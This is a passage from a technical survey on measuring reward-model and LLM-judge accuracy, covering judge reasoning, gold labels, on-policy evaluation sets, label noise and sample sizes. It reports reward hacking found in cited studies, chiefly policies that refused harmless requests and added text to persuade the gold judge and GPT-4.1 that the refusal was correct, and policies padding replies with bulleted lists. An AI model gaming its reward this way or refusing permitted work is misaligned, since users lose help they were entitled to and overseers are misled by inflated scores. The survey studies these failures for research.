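The judge also influences which pairs the policy learns from. Raychev and colleagues had it read each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdicts conflicted. If one verdict was unreadable, the other decided the label. Two judges can therefore give the policy different training pairs from the same stories. The team had tried to make the reasoning judges more consistent with an extra reward for being right in both orders. But the bonus multiplied every correct output's reward in a group by the same factor, and GRPO rescales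 the rewards within each group, so it had practically no effect.

### What the gold ratings leave open

The experiment compares supervised fine-tuning without reasoning to GRPO with reasoning. As Raychev and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore cannot show whether the written reasoning, the training method or the combination caused the worse policies.

The team also did not check the gold judge against people on any policy's stories. The results from Fein and colleagues are a reason to expect less than 79% agreement there. The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original model's preferences when the text is very different from their training data. If so, the gold judge and the answer-only judges might agree about a policy's stories because they started with similar preferences.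 The team has not tested this by comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on early and late stories.

The judges' accuracy on the policies' stories is also unknown. The saved records show which versions of the policies competed, but not which prompt and stories each verdict was about, so Raychev and colleagues could not compare the training judge's verdicts with the gold judge's on the same pairs. The falling gold ratings suggest that the reasoning judges lost accuracy as the policies changed, or that their errors became more harmful, but neither explanation can be confirmed without pairwise accuracy on the policies' stories.

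As a check on the gold judge, a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best version of each policy in two settings that used a 4B policy. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The total is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the paper calls the check inconclusive.

The Qwen3-235B check doesn't settle which policy is better, but it gives some evidence about the size of the gap. The gold ratings imply that the answer-only policies should have won about 69% and 82% of these comparisons, but they won 43% and 63% with Qwen3-235B as the judge. Some of this difference is expected because the team chose the versions with the highest gold ratings, which are probably partly luck. The check also used only one verdict per pair, and its judge was another Qwen3 model. Still, the answer-only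 policies' advantage is probably smaller than the gold judge's ratings imply, and with 4B judges there may be none.

### A second study, where reasoning judges did better

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result for reasoning. Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores a response from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores for responses from a pool of language models, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with GRPO. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

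| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Gold score rises, then falls |
| Answer-only, 14B, with the gold judge's grading criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Gold score rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | Gold score keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | Gold score keeps rising |

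Agreement on fixed responses was a poor predictor of policy quality here too. The 4B reasoning judge in the fourth row agrees with the gold judge less than either answer-only judge does, and almost exactly as much as the 8B judge trained with GRPO alone, but the policies trained with it got much higher gold scores.

Liu and colleagues read the responses behind these scores and found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge by refusing harmless requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected from one policy, an 8B Llama model, did this. Changing the judge's instructions did not fix the problem. The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing prompts. A gold judge can therefore be badly wrong about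 a trained policy's responses even if it is a much stronger model than the policy.

In both studies, reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, the kind Raychev and colleagues used, produced policies that exploited them. The judges that did best in each study were also the ones that most resembled the gold judge. Answer-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, which had an answer-only gold judge, while Liu and colleagues used a reasoning gold judge and got the best results from judges that had imitated its reasoning. This fits the idea that a high gold rating partly reflects shared preferences, including shared mistakes, but the studies also differ in task, training data and algorithm, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. A good test would be to swap the gold judges, using an answer-only one for Liu and colleagues' policies and a reasoning one for Raychev and colleagues'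 stories.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B as released with RRM-32B, a larger model that other researchers had trained to judge responses. The two reasoning judges score almost equally well on three benchmarks. The table also shows how often a judge gave the correct verdict but for reasons that did not match a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Mismatched reasons, Qwen3-14B | Mismatched reasons, RRM-32B |
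|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human-preference part | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response that another model, Step3-VL-10B, had written in advance. The reward was +1 if the judge chose the policy's response, and −1 if it did not or if the response was much longer than the reference. The reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction-following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues show the collapse in a chart but give no figures for it.

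They attribute the collapse to the reasons behind RRM-32B's verdicts. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because that reply uses a bulleted list. A fixed benchmark counts this verdict as correct. In training, the policy can earn the same reward by adding lists to any reply, even an unsympathetic one.

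The comparison doesn't prove this, because the judges differ in more than their reasons. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same series as the policy, and RRM-32B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B. Each judge was used in one training run. The fixed reference responses could also matter, because a judge's general preference for one model's style does not cancel out when a different model wrote the reference.

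Another weakness of the measure of mismatched reasons is that it would favour Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3 it summarised comments from human annotators, but for the other two benchmarks it saw only the correct verdict and had to supply reasons for it. Gemini 3 Pro's own verdicts had the fewest mismatched reasons of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, though it may well be a good judge. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 cases and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.90).

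Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoid part of this problem by starting from reasons people gave. They used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into separate points, then measured how many of those points each of 19 language models mentioned. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the annotators' reasons was almost 50% lower. The best models matched only about 40% of the annotators' points.

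Lai and colleagues next tried to fix the judges' reasons. In training, they rewarded some judges for correct verdicts alone and others only when both the verdict and the reasons were right, then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Right verdict and matching reasons | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
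| Qwen3-8B, as released | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, as released | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the 14B judge more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy trained with it was hardly better. Rewarding reasons as well gave the best policy at each size, about 2 points better than the policies trained with judges rewarded only for verdicts. Those gains came mostly from chat tests such as WildBench and Arena-Hard, where another model grades the answers.

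Lai and colleagues report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's average, against 0.95 for the share of verdicts that are right and have matching reasons. These figures include the collapsed RRM-32B run. Without this outlier, the correlations for the six judges in the table are 0.81 and 0.90, so accuracy is a fairly good guide. Leaving it out also raises accuracy's correlation from 0.38 to 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and from 0.22 to 0.65 on PPE. The share of right verdicts with matching reasons is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but by much less than in the published figures.

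A judge's written reasons also may not have determined its verdict, and Lai and colleagues measured those reasons on fixed benchmarks, not on the policy's responses. To test whether the policy exploited the flaw they describe, they could ask people to label pairs of responses from the collapsed run, then compare RRM-32B's verdicts with those labels on pairs with and without features such as bulleted lists.

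## How to build a fresh evaluation set and read a drop in accuracy

To measure how accurate a reward model is on the policy it trains, a developer needs pairs of responses that the policy wrote recently, with new gold labels. These pairs make up an on-policy evaluation set. (Malik and colleagues use "on-policy" to mean a shared lineage instead.) The earlier test sets each left a possible cause of a drop in accuracy unchecked. Lin and colleagues had no matching pairs from the old generators, Hong and colleagues took all their labels from one gold reward model, and Frick and colleagues gave each generator different questions. A developer who controls the policy can avoid these problems.

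### The procedure in order

1. Set aside prompts before training starts. They should come from the same distribution as the policy's training prompts, and neither the policy nor the reward model should train on them or on near-copies.
2. Save the policy at the start, at several points during training and at the end.
3. Sample about eight responses per prompt from each saved version, with the same sampling settings as in training.
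4. Form pairs from two responses by the same version to the same prompt.
5. Build a matched set. Take one or more generators from the reward model's training data, have them answer the same prompts, and form pairs in the same way. Some of UltraFeedback's generators may no longer be available, but the open-weight ones, such as Vicuna, are.
6. Shuffle the pairs from all the models together, hide who wrote them, and have one labeller judge every pair in both orders.
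7. Have people check a random sample of the labels, separately for the policy and the matched set.
8. Calculate the reward model's accuracy on each version of the policy and on the matched set, with confidence intervals.

Testing only before and after training can miss a loss of accuracy in between, as in the example of the stock opening line. Without a matched set, an accuracy of 64% on the policy's pairs is hard to interpret, because pairs from a single model tend to be harder anyway.

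### Random pairs and extreme pairs

The tester can draw two of eight responses at random or take the two that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and this choice has a large effect on accuracy. Suppose the reward model's scores and the gold scores are both normally distributed, and the reward model gets 70% of random pairs right. Two random responses are on average 1.1 standard deviations apart in score, while the highest and lowest of eight are on average 2.8 apart. The same reward model would get about 91% of these extreme pairs right. The result is the same if the tester picks the extremes by gold score.

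Random pairs are the better default because they resemble the pairs in online DPO and test every reward model on the same pairs. Pairing the responses that each reward model scores highest and lowest would test each model on different pairs. But Lin and colleagues trained their policies on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and a developer who does the same should measure accuracy on both random pairs and highest-lowest pairs.

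Comparing the two accuracies can also reveal overrated responses. The 91% figure assumes that the reward model's errors are no worse among the responses it scores highest than elsewhere, which may be false because training makes overrated responses more common. If accuracy on random pairs stays at 70% while accuracy on extreme pairs drops to 75%, the reward model is probably overrating some of its highest-scoring responses, which would hurt best-of-N sampling in particular.

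### Both orders, and what to do with ties

Language models that judge pairs of responses often favour whichever comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts and then judge each other's answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgements. The judges picked the first response 78% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

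Random error alone cannot produce rates that high. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p, independently each time, the winner changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. If instead the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to q = 0.88, so its single verdicts give very little information about the responses.

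Qwen's 42.1% is consistent with random error and p = 0.70. On that assumption, keeping only the pairs where both verdicts agree raises the share of labels that match the judge's real preference from 70% to 84%, but leaves 42% of the pairs without a label. With Gemma as the judge, the tester would lose almost four pairs in five.

Awuni and colleagues count a pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie and give each response half a point. A tester measuring a reward model's accuracy can either give it half credit for such pairs or leave them out. Half credit pulls accuracy towards 50%. A reward model that is right on 80% of the labelled pairs would score 67% if 42% of all pairs were ties. Leaving ties out has the opposite effect, because the remaining pairs are probably easier. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent pairs, their main measure, the judges' preference for their own family,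 rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They warn that this subset isn't representative.

Either rule is acceptable if the tester applies it to both the policy's responses and the matched set and reports the share of ties in each. A rising share during training is evidence that the policy's responses are becoming harder to tell apart. Human labellers should also have a tie option, because forcing a choice turns real ties into random labels.

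### Where gold labels come from and how they go wrong

| Source | Cost per label | Characteristic error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | Disagreement on close pairs, and a liking for polished but wrong answers | Several raters per pair, and an expert-labelled sample |
| Checkable answers | Almost nothing | Bad reasoning with a right final answer counts as correct, and most chat prompts have no answer key | Read a sample of the correct responses |
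| Stronger judge model | Low | Preference for the first response, for its own family's text and for familiar wording | Both orders, a judge from another family, human labels |
| Gold reward model | Almost nothing | Consistent errors that may grow as the policy moves away from the gold model's training data | Human labels on the latest version of the policy |

Human labels need checking too. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained raters score each of 5,364 responses on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers planted edited responses that deserved low scores and removed raters who repeatedly failed to score them low. A more experienced team scored 210 responses, and the regular raters matched those scores 91% of the time on average.

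All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.28. When most responses get similar scores, raters often agree even if they can't tell good responses from slightly better ones. Responses from a single policy may well get similar scores, so raw agreement between labellers is not enough to show that the labels are reliable.

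A judge's preference for its own family is difficult to measure because one family may write better responses. Awuni and colleagues first compared how often each judge chose its own family with how often it chose the others. By this measure Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), mostly because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. They then compared how often different judges chose the same family's responses. Each judge chose its own family's responses more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with the same problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgements.

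These figures do not carry over to other tasks. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made nearly the same comparison for feedback to writers. Its Gemma judge favoured Gemma models by 3.8 points and its Llama judge favoured Llama models by 2.6, but its Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on Qwen models than the other judges were. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated their own responses and those of other models in their families, relative to human scores.

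When one policy writes both responses, an equal bonus for each cancels out, but some of the judge's preference may remain because the two responses can differ in how familiar they are to the judge. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave about twice the probability per token to their own family's text, and that accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

The judge should therefore come from a different family than the policy. It should also come from a different family than the reward model, because a judge and a reward model with similar preferences will agree on some pairs that both get wrong.

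### RLAnything: labelling the policy's steps with a stronger model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) follow most of these steps in *RLAnything*. They train a policy together with a generative reward model that marks each of the policy's steps as good (1) or bad (−1). The tasks include OSWorld, where the policy operates a computer, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

The test tasks for the reward model came from categories or sets held out of training, and the policy model attempted each one 16 times. A stronger model then judged every step eight times, and the majority verdict became the gold label. For OSWorld, the policy model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and the labeller was Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. For ALFWorld, they were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B.

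Majority voting removes most random errors. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of eight is right 94% of the time, wrong 1% of the time and tied 4 to 4 in the other 5%. An odd number of verdicts would be better because it avoids ties. But all eight verdicts come from one model with one set of instructions, so voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The labeller is also from the same Qwen series as the reward model, and the protocol includes no human labels for the steps.

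Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a different labeller and then with a different generator. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on single steps before and after the full training procedure.

| Task | Steps written by | Labelled by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-72B | 83.4% | 89.9% |
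| OSWorld | OpenCUA-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 40.5% | 52.2% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | 56.5% | 72.7% |

The reward model improved in every row, whichever labeller was used, but its measured accuracy depended on the labeller. With the steps unchanged, a new labeller lowered it by 1.4 to 6.5 points. A developer who changed labellers between two checkpoints could easily mistake this drop for the reward model getting worse.

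The ALFWorld rows also show that a simple comparison of generators can mislead. The reward model was trained on a Qwen policy's steps, yet after training it was 16 points more accurate on steps from Llama, an unseen generator, than on Qwen's. It was already 9.5 points more accurate on Llama's steps before training, so these steps were probably easier to judge.

On OSWorld, the trained reward model was 1.7 points less accurate on responses from the unseen generator, but it was already 1.3 points less accurate on them before training. Developers can always make this comparison for a generative reward model, which can judge responses before training, but not for an ordinary reward model, whose final layer starts out random.

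For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the labeller with the unit tests that come with the dataset, counting a program as correct if it passed all of them. These labels are easy to produce and have almost no random error, but they miss any mistake that the tests don't cover.

Wang and colleagues also took all the steps from the policy models before training, so the protocol measures how the reward model improves on a fixed set of attempts. To measure drift, they would have to collect new attempts from the trained policies and label them in the same way.

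### Labelling only the pairs on which reward models disagree

Labels are expensive, and many pairs do not help to choose between two reward models because both prefer the same answer. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore select the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They used 1,000 prompts from six existing tests, rewritten by a language model to be harder and less likely to appear in anyone's training data. Five models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, answered each prompt. Ten public reward models scored all 5,000 answers, and the team rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1.

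For each two reward models A and B, the method looks for the pair of answers that maximises

| [A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2] − [B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2] |

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. Luo and colleagues kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy for each of the 45 combinations of two reward models. They therefore had 450 pairs to label, instead of the 10,000 possible with five answers to each prompt.

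Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each pair. When only one of the two reward models agreed with Claude, that reward model scored a win. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the wins into a ranking.

To check the labels, three researchers also judged 200 of the pairs, and Claude agreed with their majority vote 94.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with it almost as often. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel of judges matched the human labels on only 57.1% of 266 pairs, but that study used weaker judges, allowed ties, and included only pairs on which two annotators had agreed. The pairs on which reward models disagree most may also be easy for a good judge, if one answer has an obvious flaw that some reward models miss.

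The ranking differed considerably from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse and came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs, came first with 91.6%.

Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that static benchmarks overestimate some reward models. The labeller's preferences may also contribute to the changes. In one of their examples, two answers about whether lemmings follow each other off cliffs make almost the same points. Claude prefers the more comprehensive answer, while a Skywork reward model prefers the shorter one.

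The 24.9% is not an ordinary accuracy, because when two reward models disagree on a pair, one of them must be wrong. The average over all reward models is therefore bound to be near 50%, and in the published ranking it is 49.9%. The method can rank reward models, and its rankings were stable over five repeated runs, but it cannot measure how much accuracy a reward model loses on a new policy. The pairs also mix generators, so a reward model can raise its score by recognising the better generator.

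A developer can get some of the savings without this drawback by drawing random pairs from the policy and labelling only those on which two reward models disagree. Suppose the reward models have accuracies of 72% and 68% and disagree on 20% of pairs. Then the better model alone is right on 12% of all pairs, and the other alone is right on 8%. About 970 random pairs are enough to detect this difference with 80% probability, and the developer needs to label only about 195 of them. To measure accuracy, the developer also needs to label a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.

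Luo and colleagues also used their method to find training data. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 contentious pairs raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8 to 59.9 but lowered its score on the Focus questions by 5.4 points. They did not compare this model with one fine-tuned on 4,500 random pairs.

### How label errors change measured accuracy

The formula that estimated label noise in OpenAI's summaries also gives the accuracy that a tester will measure. If the reward model is right on a share a of pairs, the labels are right on a share r, and their errors are independent, then

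measured accuracy = a · r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Suppose the reward model is right on 80% of pairs. With labels that are 90% reliable, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. With labels that are 75% reliable, it is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. Measured accuracy falls by nine points although the reward model has not changed. This could happen if a policy's responses become more similar to each other during training, so the labeller makes more mistakes.

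Labels can be even less reliable. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulated labels with the Bradley–Terry model, they differed from the noiseless labels in 33.6% of 300,000 cases. On such labels, the same reward model would score 60%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy labels in public preference datasets regardless of the source of the annotations, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. This is one reason to use the same prompts for the policy and the matched set.

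If r is known, the tester can solve the equation for a:

a = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

A measured accuracy of 65% and a label reliability of r = 0.75 give a corrected accuracy of 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%. The correction is sensitive to r. If the tester instead estimates r = 0.80, the same 65% gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

The assumption of independent errors often fails. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates human labellers who make more mistakes when two responses have similar gold scores. With its default setting, the label is right 62% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Reward models are also less accurate on close pairs, so labellers and reward models tend to err on the same pairs. They may also share a bias, such as favouring long answers.

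Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general formula, which allows the labeller to have different error rates on correct and incorrect cases. They apply it to judges that mark single answers. In a test of reward models, a case is correct if the reward model picked the better response:

measured accuracy = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) · a + (1 − q₀)

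Here q₁ is the probability that the labeller agrees with the reward model when the reward model is right, and q₀ is the probability that the labeller disagrees when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the labels are still correct on 90% of pairs overall, but the labeller makes the same mistake on 40% of the pairs the reward model gets wrong. Then q₀ = 0.6 and q₁ = 0.975, and a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs has a measured accuracy of 86%.

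To estimate q₁ and q₀, the tester needs pairs with trusted human labels. In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and getting a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited labels from the judge. An interval that wide is narrow enough to detect a nine-point error but not a two-point one.

They also show that the correction remains valid on new data as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Fiedler measured the judges' reliability as q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

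| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 and 11.5 points behind according to the judges' verdicts. Using one set of error rates for both generators widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. In mathematics, the differences in reliability were within the margin of error.

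People should check the policy's labels and the matched set's labels separately, because a judge that is reliable on the matched set may not be reliable on the policy. Fiedler also recommends weakening the claim when these checks find problems, instead of searching for a correction that gives a better answer.

### How many pairs are enough

If a reward model is right on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). At 70% accuracy on 500 pairs, the standard error is √(0.21/500), or 2.05 percentage points, so the interval is 70% plus or minus 4 points.

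Detecting a drop takes many more pairs, because both the policy's accuracy and the matched set's are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses a standard formula for the number of items needed to detect a given difference with 80% power, meaning that a real difference of that size would be statistically significant in 80% of repeated tests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

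Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67% requires 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.0009, or about 3,760 pairs in each set. Detecting a fall from 71.5% to 68.5% requires about 3,660, so 3,700 is a reasonable figure for a 3-point drop around 70%.

| Pairs in each set | 95% interval at 70% accuracy | Smallest drop from 70% detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ± 6.4 points | 13 points |
| 500 | ± 4.0 points | 8 points |
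| 1,000 | ± 2.8 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 points | 4 points |
| 3,760 | ± 1.5 points | 3 points |

Label errors increase the number of pairs needed because they shrink the measured drop. With 90% reliable labels and independent errors, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 77% appears as a fall from 74% to 71.6%, which takes about 5,400 pairs in each set to detect. With 75% reliable labels, it appears as a fall from 65% to 63.5%, which takes about 16,000, so a less reliable judge can cost more overall even if each label is cheaper.

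Pairs that share a prompt are not independent either. Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 pairs, and one unusually good response affects 15 of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

If each prompt has m pairs and their results have an average correlation of c, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 3,760 to about 7,100, which takes about 710 prompts.

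A simple way to get the right interval is to repeatedly resample whole prompts with replacement and recalculate accuracy each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. It cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Because the policy and the matched set answer the same prompts, a prompt that is hard to judge for one is probably hard for the other. Miller shows that analysing the difference prompt by prompt lowers the variance in proportion to this correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 reduces the number of pairs needed by about a fifth. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs also needs far fewer pairs than comparing one reward model on two sets.

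Testing more checkpoints raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer compares five checkpoints with the matched set at the usual 5% level and accuracy has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

### What else lowers accuracy when the generator changes

| Possible cause | Why accuracy falls | Control |
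|---|---|---|
| Closer pairs | The two responses differ less in quality | Compare pairs with similar gold margins in both sets |
| Higher quality | The training data has few comparisons between good responses | Add a familiar generator of similar quality to the matched set |
| Length and style | The reward model scores length or formatting instead of content | Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and in which it is shorter |
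| A different or less reliable labeller | More of the gold labels are wrong, or they follow another standard | Use one labeller, shuffle the sets, and check a sample of each against human labels |

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a general way to split a drop in a model's performance into three parts: more of the harder examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between inputs and correct outputs, and examples that were rare or absent in training. A drop caused by response pairs that are closer in quality belongs to the first part, and one caused by a change of labeller belongs to the second. A test on unseen generators is meant to detect the third.

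A simple version of this split uses the gold margin, for example the difference between two gold scores or the share of labellers who voted for the winner. Suppose the tester divides the pairs into close and clear ones:

| | Share of close pairs | Accuracy on close pairs | Accuracy on clear pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set | 50% | 62% | 86% | 74.0% |
| Policy | 80% | 60% | 84% | 64.8% |

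The overall drop is 9.2 points. If the matched set also had 80% close pairs, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 86 = 66.8%. So 7.2 points of the drop come from the larger share of close pairs, and the other 2.0 come from lower accuracy on pairs of similar difficulty. Detecting a 2-point difference requires several thousand pairs in each set. The split could also be wrong if the gold reward model misjudges the policy's responses, because unreliable gold margins could put many pairs in the wrong group.

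Controls for length and style need more caution because they can hide the failure the tester is looking for. If a policy has learned to write long answers because the reward model overrates them, accuracy will drop little or not at all on pairs of equal length, but it would drop clearly on pairs in which the shorter response is better. The tester should therefore report the uncontrolled accuracy as well.

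The most direct control is to label extra pairs from the policy, add them to the training data of a second reward model, and test both reward models on the remaining pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this closed less than half of the accuracy gap between the policy's pairs and UltraFeedback's. Any gain must have come from training on the policy's responses, since both reward models had the same test pairs and labeller. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, since more training pairs or a larger reward model might close some of it.
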